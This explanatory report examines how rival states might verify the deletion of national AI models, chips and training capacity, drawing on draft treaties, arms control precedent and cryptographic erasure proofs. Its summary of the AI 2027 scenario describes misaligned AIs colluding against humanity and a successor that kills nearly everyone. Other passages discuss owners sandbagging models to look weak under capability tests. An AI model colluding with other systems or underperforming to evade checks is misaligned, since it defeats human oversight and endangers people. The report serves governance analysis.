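# Verifying that rival powers have dismantled their national AI systems

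## What rival powers would have to prove

Verified dismantlement of national AI systems is a proposed form of arms control in which rival states would give up their most advanced AI models, along with the means of running and rebuilding them, and show one another that they had done so. A national AI system includes the models of a state's companies as well as its government's own. The states would first design a joint system to replace the national ones. No state has agreed to such an arrangement, and the idea comes mostly from scenarios and draft treaties. However, the United States and China have an official dialogue on AI, which the think tank IFP has urged Washington to use to prepare verification measures.

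The weak point of such a settlement is that one side could secretly keep a working copy of its model after the other deletes its own. The honest side would then have disarmed alone. Both sides know this before they sign, so suspicion may be enough to prevent a deal even if neither intends to cheat.

### The Consensus-1 deal

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of an AI race between the United States and China, describes such a settlement in one of its two endings. In that ending the race continues, and by 2028 both countries have AI systems well beyond human ability, which help them build up new weapons. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace the American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart with Consensus-1, a successor whose purpose is the flourishing of both countries. The two national AIs design the new model and its hardware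 together. Then, under international monitoring, America ceremonially replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1, and China carries out a similar procedure.

The deal in the story is a sham because the AIs that negotiate it are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals other than the ones their makers intended, and they bargain with each other at humanity's expense. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Hidden copies have little to do with this outcome, and flawless inspection of the exchange would not have prevented it. The story is therefore useful as a statement of terms, but it is not evidence on whether states can verify dismantlement. It describes the exchange in about one sentence and doesn't mention stored copies of Agent-5.

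The other ending deals more directly with verification. In it, human diplomats in December 2027 consider a pause, a merged project and an international inspectorate. Their engineers think the technical checks would work, but neither government is convinced that the checks can guarantee the other side's honesty. Neither wants to be seen giving in, and they reach no agreement.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has another Consensus-1 and describes the mechanics in more detail. This version needs new chips that can run only the joint model, and factories take nearly a year to make enough of them. In the meantime, the parties shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a model on them. Intelligence agencies search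 for undeclared, or "dark", computing power and hope that it stays below 5% of the total. Earlier in the scenario, a Chinese company stops running a stolen American model but keeps the file so that it can restart the model if it changes its mind. The same model later spreads so widely over public websites that no authority can recall it.

### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a comparatively short program applies to whatever the user types in. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds example data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides a model's life into initial training; later fine-tuning, which shapes its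 behaviour more closely; and inference, the use of the finished model to do work. "Running" a model means inference.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres contain many types of chip, so analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A processor with half the H100's computing power counts as half a unit. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common for training, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 of them would need about two months for a run of GPT-4's size. The fictional American company in *AI 2027* has 2.5 million H100-equivalents and could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times the size of GPT-4's, in 150 days.

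Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would be a two-terabyte file. It would fit on a portable drive, and about 25 H100s have enough memory to hold it ready for use. According to Harack and colleagues, creating the largest models of their time took tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, while someone with an openly released model could make small changes to it and use it lightly for thousands of dollars. The gap narrows for heavy use. Recent "reasoning" models do much more computation per answer, and a state that wanted hundreds of thousands of copies working at once would still need large data centres.

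### The parts of a national AI system

Harack and colleagues name data, algorithms and computing hardware as the basic inputs to AI, all of which depend on skilled people. A slightly finer division is more useful for dismantlement, because the parts differ in how an inspector could access them.

| Part | What it is | What an inspector can count | What may remain after destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
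| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Only the copies that the owner presents | Any earlier copy, identical to the original |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Only the copies that the owner presents | Any earlier copy, from which training can resume |
| Training data | Text, images, recorded tasks and other examples | Storage devices, but hardly their duplicates | Duplicates, and public material that anyone can collect again |
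| Code | Programs that train and run the model | Storage devices, but hardly their duplicates | Duplicates, and what the programmers remember |
| Chips | The processors that do the computing | The chips themselves, one by one | Nothing of the chip, though a factory can make another |
| Skilled people | Researchers and engineers | Persons, but not what they know | Their knowledge |

Chips are the only part of an AI system that an inspector can count and an owner cannot duplicate at will. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which describes a later AI Futures Project proposal, points out that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. It adds that most existing chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide easily. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working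 paper, compares chips with other things inspectors might track, and finds that electric power has too many other uses and that stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

The other parts are much harder. Harack and colleagues think a state could in theory control data, but would find it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody had copied it. They think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. Rules on algorithms would depend on controlling those same people, since a researcher who remembers how a training method works can write the code again. Researchers would still need data, chips and time to turn what they remember into a working model, so dismantlement can delay rebuilding but cannot rule it out.

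### Three claims that something is absent

A party to the settlement would have to support three claims: that it has deleted the covered weights, that it has retired the chips that ran them or converted those chips to serve only the joint system, and that it has ended the training that could produce a replacement.

Inspectors can witness only part of each of these. They can watch a technician overwrite a drive or shred a processor, but the other side mainly wants to know that no other copy sits in a backup archive or a friendly third country, and that no other chips are running in an undeclared building. Training doesn't even have a natural last day to witness. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that "finishes training" is already something of a misnomer, because developers keep updating their models with new data and partial retraining. One idle data centre would not prove that training had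 stopped either, since a developer can spread a single training run over several sites.

A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it. To show that it lacks one, it has to supply a lot of evidence of different kinds, and even that provides only a degree of confidence. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. For example, a state might credibly account for what one research team does but have great difficulty showing that no other team exists.

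Inspectors cope with the asymmetry by starting from declarations, which make definite statements they can test, and by looking separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They can also track an essential input whose total stock is known and finite, since every unit they account for leaves less for a secret programme. This works reasonably well for chips, though Harack and colleagues caution that secret chip production would make the known total misleading. Because training needs many chips, tracking them also gives some support to the claim that training has ended.

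Accounting for computing power does almost nothing to verify that a state has deleted its model weights, because weights are easy to copy and a stored copy uses no computing power. Baker and colleagues limit their accounting scheme to "large-scale" computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. A copy on a drive in a safe is outside any such scheme until someone loads it.

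Partial success also means different things for chips and for weights. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, proposes a US-China deal that doesn't require dismantlement but lets companies keep training models in data centres that both countries audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan assumes that the parties can locate about 98.5% of existing chips and treats the missing 1.5% as a manageable danger. This is coherent, because a small share of the chips does only a small share of the computing. *AI 2027* uses the same rule of thumb, estimating that research on a hidden cluster with 5% of the former computing power would go about 5% as fast. Destroying 99 of 100 copies of a model's weights does not reduce the danger in the same way, because the owner still has the whole model and can use it to whatever extent the available chips allow.

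The three claims therefore depend on one another. Hidden weights are of limited use without hidden chips, and hidden chips are more dangerous if their owner has kept the weights and can skip the training. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. They also say that this ignores small violations that add up. A stored copy of the weights and a modest undeclared cluster are violations of this kind.

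### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything a state reports is true, and a complete one, which leaves out nothing the state should have reported.

Suppose that a party declares ten copies of its model, and inspectors confirm that each is genuine and watch the party destroy them. If one file had held a weaker model under a false label, the declaration would have been incorrect, and a good test might have exposed it. But if all ten are genuine and the party had made eleven, every statement the inspectors tested was true, and their records are the same as if there had been only ten. Watching the destruction more closely would not help them. The error lies in the baseline declaration, the first inventory against which they count everything later. Only evidence from outside that declaration, such as a log of file transfers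 or an engineer's testimony, could reveal the eleventh copy.

The distinction became urgent for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, after a failure of this kind in Iraq. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons programme there (US Department of Energy, 2021), although Iraq was under safeguards at the time. The agency already had the right and the duty to cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but it has acknowledged that the system it had developed up to the early 1990s had only a limited ability to deal with completeness. In 1993 it began a programme to correct this, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement under which states report more of their nuclear activities (IAEA, 2022).

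Even with these powers, the agency aims only for "credible assurances", and the IAEA glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible. Nuclear inspectors look for a physical material that comes out of mines and large plants. Inspectors checking that model weights had been deleted would be looking for a file, so it would be surprising if they could meet a higher standard.

### Where the evidence comes from

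Nobody has dismantled a national AI system under inspection, so the evidence is indirect and comes from several fields. Draft treaties and existing laws show which models and chips an agreement might cover. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the FLOP used in training runs and track chips to check compliance. Cryptographers have worked out what a device can prove about its own memory, but this falls short of what a treaty would need, because no protocol can show that nobody copied an ordinary file beforehand. Engineers have tested both methods of wiping AI hardware and instruments that might detect whether a chip is training a model.

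Baker and colleagues distinguish six layers of verification for computing as a whole. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, which are taps on the network between chips and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip and device layers until much more research is done. They think the human layers could start with little preparation, but are uncertain how well they would work. The human layers matter most for a copy in a safe, because it takes people to make and guard the copy.

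Estimates of how many chips a country could hide give some idea of what it could do with a model it secretly kept. The elimination of missiles, warheads, and chemical and biological weapons provides the only record of governments under real inspection, including some that lied. Strategic analysis can help estimate how much advantage one hidden copy would give against a stronger joint system, which affects how much proof the parties would need before signing.

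## Which AI systems to cover: draft treaties and existing law

Before either side can delete its national AI system, both have to agree on which files and machines belong to it. No agreement has settled this yet. The closest texts are draft treaties that would limit the training of new models, and laws that require developers of large models to carry out testing and reporting. These texts were written for other purposes, but they also had to specify which models they cover, and most do so by the amount of computing used in training.

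Mistakes about which systems to cover would do more harm under a dismantlement agreement than under a reporting law. If a harmless model is covered, a reporting law only makes its developer do some needless paperwork, while a dismantlement agreement makes its owner give up the model. If the agreement leaves out a dangerous model, a rival can keep it without violating the agreement.

### Thresholds in drafts and laws

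*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for verifying them. Only four give figures for training. The strictest of these comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

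| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Licence or monitoring of clusters above (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | 10²² | No figure | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |

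(Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre give their cluster limits in operations per second; the table converts them at 10¹⁵ per H100.)

The computing limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times MIRI's limit and a fiftieth of Miotti and Aguirre's.

Existing laws set thresholds towards the upper end of this range. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ as a reference point, the Chinese standards committee TC260 has a special tier near the same figure, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold. The article also reports a proposal for an international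 reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond the previous state of the art. It is mildly encouraging that American and Chinese drafters separately arrived at similar numbers. But they chose those numbers to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, and a government that accepts a threshold for that purpose may still refuse to delete the models above it.

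### The MIRI draft in detail

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft, has the most complete definitions. It defines a "training run" as any computation that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and reinforces what succeeds. Developers must count operations in a standard 16-bit format or in the format they use, whichever gives the higher total, so they can't lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic.

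MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training, or "post-training", including any training of a model that predates the agreement. MIRI added this limit because 50 to 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, many with public weights.

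The hardware rule covers any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, which it calls a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task over a network. Within 120 days, each state would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The threshold is a judgement call. It is twice what If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, called clearly safe, according to a note to the version on the book's website.

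The hardware limit is low enough that nobody could finish an illegal training run on an unmonitored cluster in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

MIRI's cluster definition works for the draft's purpose, which is to stop new training while people go on using existing models. It works much less well for dismantlement. Holding a trillion-weight model in memory takes about 25 H100s, which is over the limit. But if the owner compresses each weight from sixteen bits to four, usually with a modest loss of quality, seven H100s are enough, which is under the limit. An agreement that borrowed this definition would therefore allow a secretly kept model to run on hardware that nobody has to declare, though only for light use.

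### What training compute misses

MIRI says it would rather limit capability directly, but it uses compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That reason is weaker for dismantlement, where the models already exist and inspectors could test them.

Inspectors would also have trouble reading the compute off the model. A common estimate of training compute is

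C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. An inspector can count N in the file, but D isn't recorded there. A trillion-weight model that had seen 10 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A file of the same size trained on 150 billion tokens would have taken 9 × 10²³, just inside MIRI's limit. To tell them apart, the inspector needs training logs from the owner, or has to infer the answer from how well the model performs. California's legislators seem to have seen the difficulty. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, lists the factors for future reviews of SB 53's definitions, and one of them is whether outsiders can verify that a given model falls under the law.

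Algorithms also improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2029 would produce a model as capable as one that took about 8 × 10²⁵ in 2025. A little over six years of such progress would equal the thousandfold gap between the strictest and the loosest drafts. A single invention can save as much compute as years of ordinary work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is credited with a 7.2-fold saving.

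Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangers, which also means searching for ever smaller facilities. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can amend the thresholds itself, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out. In a dismantlement agreement, a falling threshold would later outlaw models that were legal at signing, and the parties would have to go through deletion again.

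Some gains don't require a larger training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that rules based on the scale of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would weaken as companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, contrary to the essay's suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". But the broader point still holds, because a model that falls below a compute threshold when a treaty is signed can become more useful later without any change to its pretraining.

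### Capability tests and the perplexity proposal

A definition by capability would cover a model based on what it can do, regardless of how it was made. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A dismantlement agreement that used a relative standard would need to fix the date of comparison, because once the parties had deleted their best models, "the most advanced" would mean either the joint successor or the weaker systems that remained. MIRI defines superintelligence in absolute terms, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody could safely test whether a model meets that definition.

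In late 2026 the leading American AI companies discussed a simpler yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its average loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed perplexity as a shared measure for limits that all developers would observe.

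On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new step. They made the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say what the first limit would be or who would check compliance.

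*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December, calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers could make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind the first drawback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

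In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain.

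Gaming is the more serious problem for dismantlement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some text that occurs, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks like this by reading the training code and briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. People might honestly disagree about subtler cases. They still favour the proposal as a first step towards slowing AI development, where it only has to work roughly and can be amended later.

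A dismantlement inspector has the harder job of deciding whether a particular file must be deleted when its owner wants it to look weak. Perplexity also describes the raw model at the end of pretraining, so the inspector would need that checkpoint, which the owner might claim to have discarded. The measure also doesn't separate old models from new ones very well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A threshold that caught the later model would probably catch the earlier one too.

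### Lists of named models

The simplest way to define a treaty's scope is to list the items it covers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that each power had to scrap. Nobody could dispute whether a particular battleship was on the list, and no navy could quickly build a copy of one.

A list of AI models would give the same clarity about the models on it, and the parties would need one anyway as part of the baseline declaration. But each side can only propose names that it knows. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's figures include an internal model more advanced than anything it had released. OpenAI disclosed that model, but a military laboratory might not disclose its own. Software is also hard to identify by name. LawAI's *How to Count AIs*, on legal liability for AI agents, describes how AI systems can copy, split and merge, so it is often unclear which one did something.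 The parties could identify a listed model by a digital fingerprint of its file, but changing a single weight changes an ordinary fingerprint. The list would also be out of date as soon as someone trained another model.

### Missiles by range, chemicals by purpose

Two arms control treaties faced similar choices, and each used more than one method to define what it covered. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It also named the existing types, such as the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, so there was no argument about whether those counted. The range rule covered any new types. If one missile of a type counted, all missiles of that type did.

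The negotiators also had to decide how to measure range. For an unlisted ballistic missile, they used the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. For a cruise missile, they used the distance it could fly in its standard design until the fuel ran out. The second rule is the better model for AI, because it depends on what the system could do at its best and not on what its owner chose to demonstrate. Even so, range remained in dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, which Russia denied. AI tests would be harder to monitor, because a state can run them indoors, while missiles are flown in the open, where the other side's radars and satellites can follow them.

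The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. The convention's schedules list particular chemicals only to guide routine inspections. Because the definition is wider than the lists, a newly invented poison falls under the ban at once. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only in 2019, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

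Defining covered systems by purpose suits AI because it has many legitimate uses, but purpose is hard to prove. With nerve agents, quantity is evidence of purpose: a laboratory that tests gas masks needs only grams, so a stockpile of tonnes suggests war. Quantity doesn't help with a model, because a single copy of the weights can be used both for medical research and to plan a cyberattack. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by presuming that unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its aims. A dismantlement agreement could likewise presume that anyone who keeps a covered model means to use it against the other party.

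### Hard cases

The table applies the three AI definitions to seven kinds of model that negotiators would have to deal with.

| Kind of model | Training compute | Measured capability | Named list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Escapes if its owner saved it before the run crossed the line | Usually escapes, with low scores | Escapes unless the entry includes checkpoints |
| Fine-tuned version | Covered if the original's compute counts | Covered unless the owner has tuned it to fail | Escapes unless the entry includes derivatives |
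| Compressed copy | Covered if the original's compute counts | Covered unless compression has cost it much ability | Escapes unless the entry includes derivatives |
| Smaller distilled model | Often escapes, because its own training is cheap | Covered if it scores high enough | Escapes unless the entry includes distilled models |
| Military model | Covered, but the records are secret | Covered, but testers may get no access | Covered only if the state admits it exists |
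| Company's model | Covered, with business records to check | Covered | Covered if the company has released or declared it |
| Open-weight model | Covered, but nobody can collect the copies | The same | The same |

An early checkpoint is much less dangerous than one from the end of pretraining, because it saves its owner only the computing already done. If a full run takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a checkpoint from just below a limit of 10²⁵ leaves four-fifths of the work still to do. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining may do badly on capability tests because it has not yet learned to solve problems or follow instructions, but one more round of training can teach it these skills. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between their scores to reinforcement learning.

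Existing law has some rules for altered models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the computing used for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a fine-tuned version of a covered model starts out above the threshold. An earlier California bill, according to the California Assembly's summary, covered a fine-tuned version only if the fine-tuning itself used more than a set amount of computing, which would have left lightly altered copies uncovered. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, defines a "substantial alteration" of a model by someone other than its developer, because a large enough change may make somebody else responsible. A dismantlement agreement, by contrast, needs to cover a copy no matter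 how much it has been altered, much like the INF Treaty's rule on types.

To enforce such a rule, inspectors would have to recognise models derived from a deleted one. The weights of fine-tuned and compressed copies usually stay numerically close to the original's, so comparing them could work, but someone would have to keep a sample of the original weights. The parties would probably want that sample to be too small to help anyone rebuild the model.

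Distilled models are harder to cover, because they share none of the original's weights. When a large model generates synthetic data to train a smaller one, the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate the data toward the smaller model's training compute, but not the compute used to train the large model. A state could spend the last weeks before signing distilling its best system into several small ones, each well under the threshold. Only a capability test, or a rule against keeping anything trained on a covered model's outputs, would cover them, and the rule would depend on training records that the owner controls.

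The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones a rival would worry about most. The Future of Life Institute's bill leaves out models made for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment, and a state could describe many weapons systems that way. The MIRI draft's training limits have no military exemption and bind both governments and private bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has suggested regulating large companies that develop AI instead of particular models. Applying this to dismantlement would mean naming the organisations, including military laboratories, and requiring each to declare every model it holds. That seems more robust than a list of models, since outsiders can check an organisation's staff, budgets and buildings, but it doesn't cover copies that are already outside these organisations.

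No definition of covered systems helps with open-weight models that people around the world have already downloaded. MIRI's draft accepts that it can't stop people from using these models and tries only to prevent large modifications, by limiting post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight, took roughly four to five times the 10²⁴ FLOP that the draft would allow for a new model. An honest agreement would have to exempt such models, so dismantlement could bring each side down only to the level of the best of them. The exemption would also need a cut-off date well before signing, or a party could save its best model by publishing it.

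### Data, code and stored outputs

Even if every covered copy were destroyed, the owner would still have the materials to make another. The MIRI draft restricts research and requires developers to show inspectors their code and data before a monitored run, but it doesn't require anyone to delete either. Larsen and colleagues describe how unused progress accumulates when developers keep improving their methods but a limit stops them from using the results. Anyone who then breaks the limit or steals the methods can catch up very fast. An owner that dismantled its programme but kept the code could do the same from the first day.

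The case for deletion is strongest for reinforcement learning materials, while deleting public web text would achieve little. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of training environments in which models practise tasks. A state that kept a similar collection could use it to train an open-weight model that no agreement can recall, and recover some of what it had given up.

Stored outputs need a rule because they can be used to train a successor model, a process called distillation. A trillion tokens of a model's answers would take up a few terabytes, about as much as the weights of a very large model. A ban on all outputs would be far too broad, since it would cover every email, report and computer program the model had helped to write. The parties could limit the ban to bulk archives and records of the model's reasoning. They would have little chance of verifying it, because an archive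 is as easy to copy as the weights. But the ban would still give staff a specific violation to report, and any archive found later would be a clear breach.

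## What cryptography can and cannot prove about deletion

Cryptographers have worked for years on how one party can prove to another that it has deleted data. Their most basic result is that, for ordinary files such as model weights, a proof of deletion shows at most that one copy is gone.

### The copying argument

Suppose inspectors and an owner agree on a procedure, however elaborate, for deleting a file of weights, W, and the owner hands over a certificate at the end.

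1. An honest owner carries out the procedure on W. The certificate can depend only on W, on the inspectors' challenges and on random choices along the way.
2. A cheating owner first copies W to a drive that has no part in the procedure. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the original is exactly as it was.
3. The cheat then carries out the procedure on the original, just as the honest owner did.
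4. The inspectors receive the same messages in both cases, with the same probabilities. Whatever test they apply, the cheat passes it as often as the honest owner.

Inspectors receive the same evidence whether or not the owner kept a copy, so better mathematics or faster computers can't help them. A log of file transfers might record the copying, but the owner controls the log. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (Kundu and Tan, 2022) also concludes that, with ordinary data, a certificate can convince its recipient only that one copy no longer exists.

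The argument relies on the owner being able to copy the data and keep the copy outside the procedure. Quantum encryption prevents the copying by storing data in a form that nobody can copy. Erasure proofs address where the copy is kept by covering the whole memory of a device. A third method, destroying an encryption key, lets any number of copies survive but makes them unreadable.

### Filling a device's memory

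*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposes a way to clean small devices, such as wireless sensors, that might carry malicious software. An infected sensor can falsely report that it is clean, so the verifier sends it as many random bits as its memory can hold and asks for them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a sensor that returns every bit must have stored every bit, which leaves no room for anything else. This proof of secure erasure does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

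Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns only a short checksum. With an ordinary checksum, the device could cheat by computing it as the data arrived, without storing the data. Their checksum therefore needs a key, which is the last few bits of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until all the data has arrived, so it has to store all of it. Sending the data to a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took about a minute.

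The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the exchange. These assumptions are reasonable when checking a sensor for a virus, but much less safe when the suspect is a state that keeps the machine on its own premises and may have built it. Perito and Tsudik note that software checks of this kind cannot work in general against someone who can modify the hardware.

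Even the amount of memory is uncertain, because flash drives contain more storage than they report. They need spare cells to replace worn ones. If the spare capacity is 7%, a common figure, then drives with a reported total of 500 terabytes have another 35 terabytes that the random data might never reach. That is more than enough to hold a trillion-weight model, which takes up two terabytes.

### How many checks are enough

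The verifier doesn't need to read everything back. It can divide the memory into blocks and ask for a random selection. If the prover has kept a fraction f of the memory for something else, each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a block that the prover can supply. The probability of passing m independent checks is

(1 − f)^m

Suppose a data centre has 500 terabytes of storage and its owner has kept one terabyte of old weights. Then f is 0.002. To catch this with 99% confidence, the verifier needs 0.998^m to be at most 0.01, so m must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.998), which is about 2,300.

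| Data kept back in 500 TB | Fraction | Checks for 99% confidence | Checks for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB (a trillion weights at four bits) | 0.1% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 TB | 0.2% | 2,300 | 3,450 |
| 2 TB (a trillion weights at sixteen bits) | 0.4% | 1,150 | 1,720 |

Perito and Tsudik give a similar example with 1% of the blocks missing and 512 checks. They report a detection probability of 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%, so a cheat would escape detection about ten times as often as the reported figure implies.

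A cleverer prover might try to beat the formula by keeping part of every block or mixing blocks together. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) prove in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that this gains very little if the blocks are large. In effect, their bound subtracts about one bit per block from the amount withheld. With four-kilobyte blocks, this raises the number of checks from 2,300 to about 2,340.

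Scale isn't a serious obstacle either. To find one terabyte in an exabyte, which is a million terabytes, the verifier would need 4.6 million checks, and the answers would total less than 20 gigabytes. The verifier can generate the random data from a secret key and recompute any block it wants to check, so it doesn't have to store a second copy. But these checks can't find a drive that the owner has not presented.

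### Labels on a graph

Filling 500 terabytes with random data over a 100-gigabit link takes about eleven hours. In *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions*, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2011) found a way to avoid sending so much data. The verifier sends a short random number, and the device has to use nearly all its memory to compute a function of that number. The number and the reply can each be as short as the output of a hash function, such as 128 bits (Kazana, 2012, *Security against space-restricted physical attacks*). A hash function turns any input into a short string that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.

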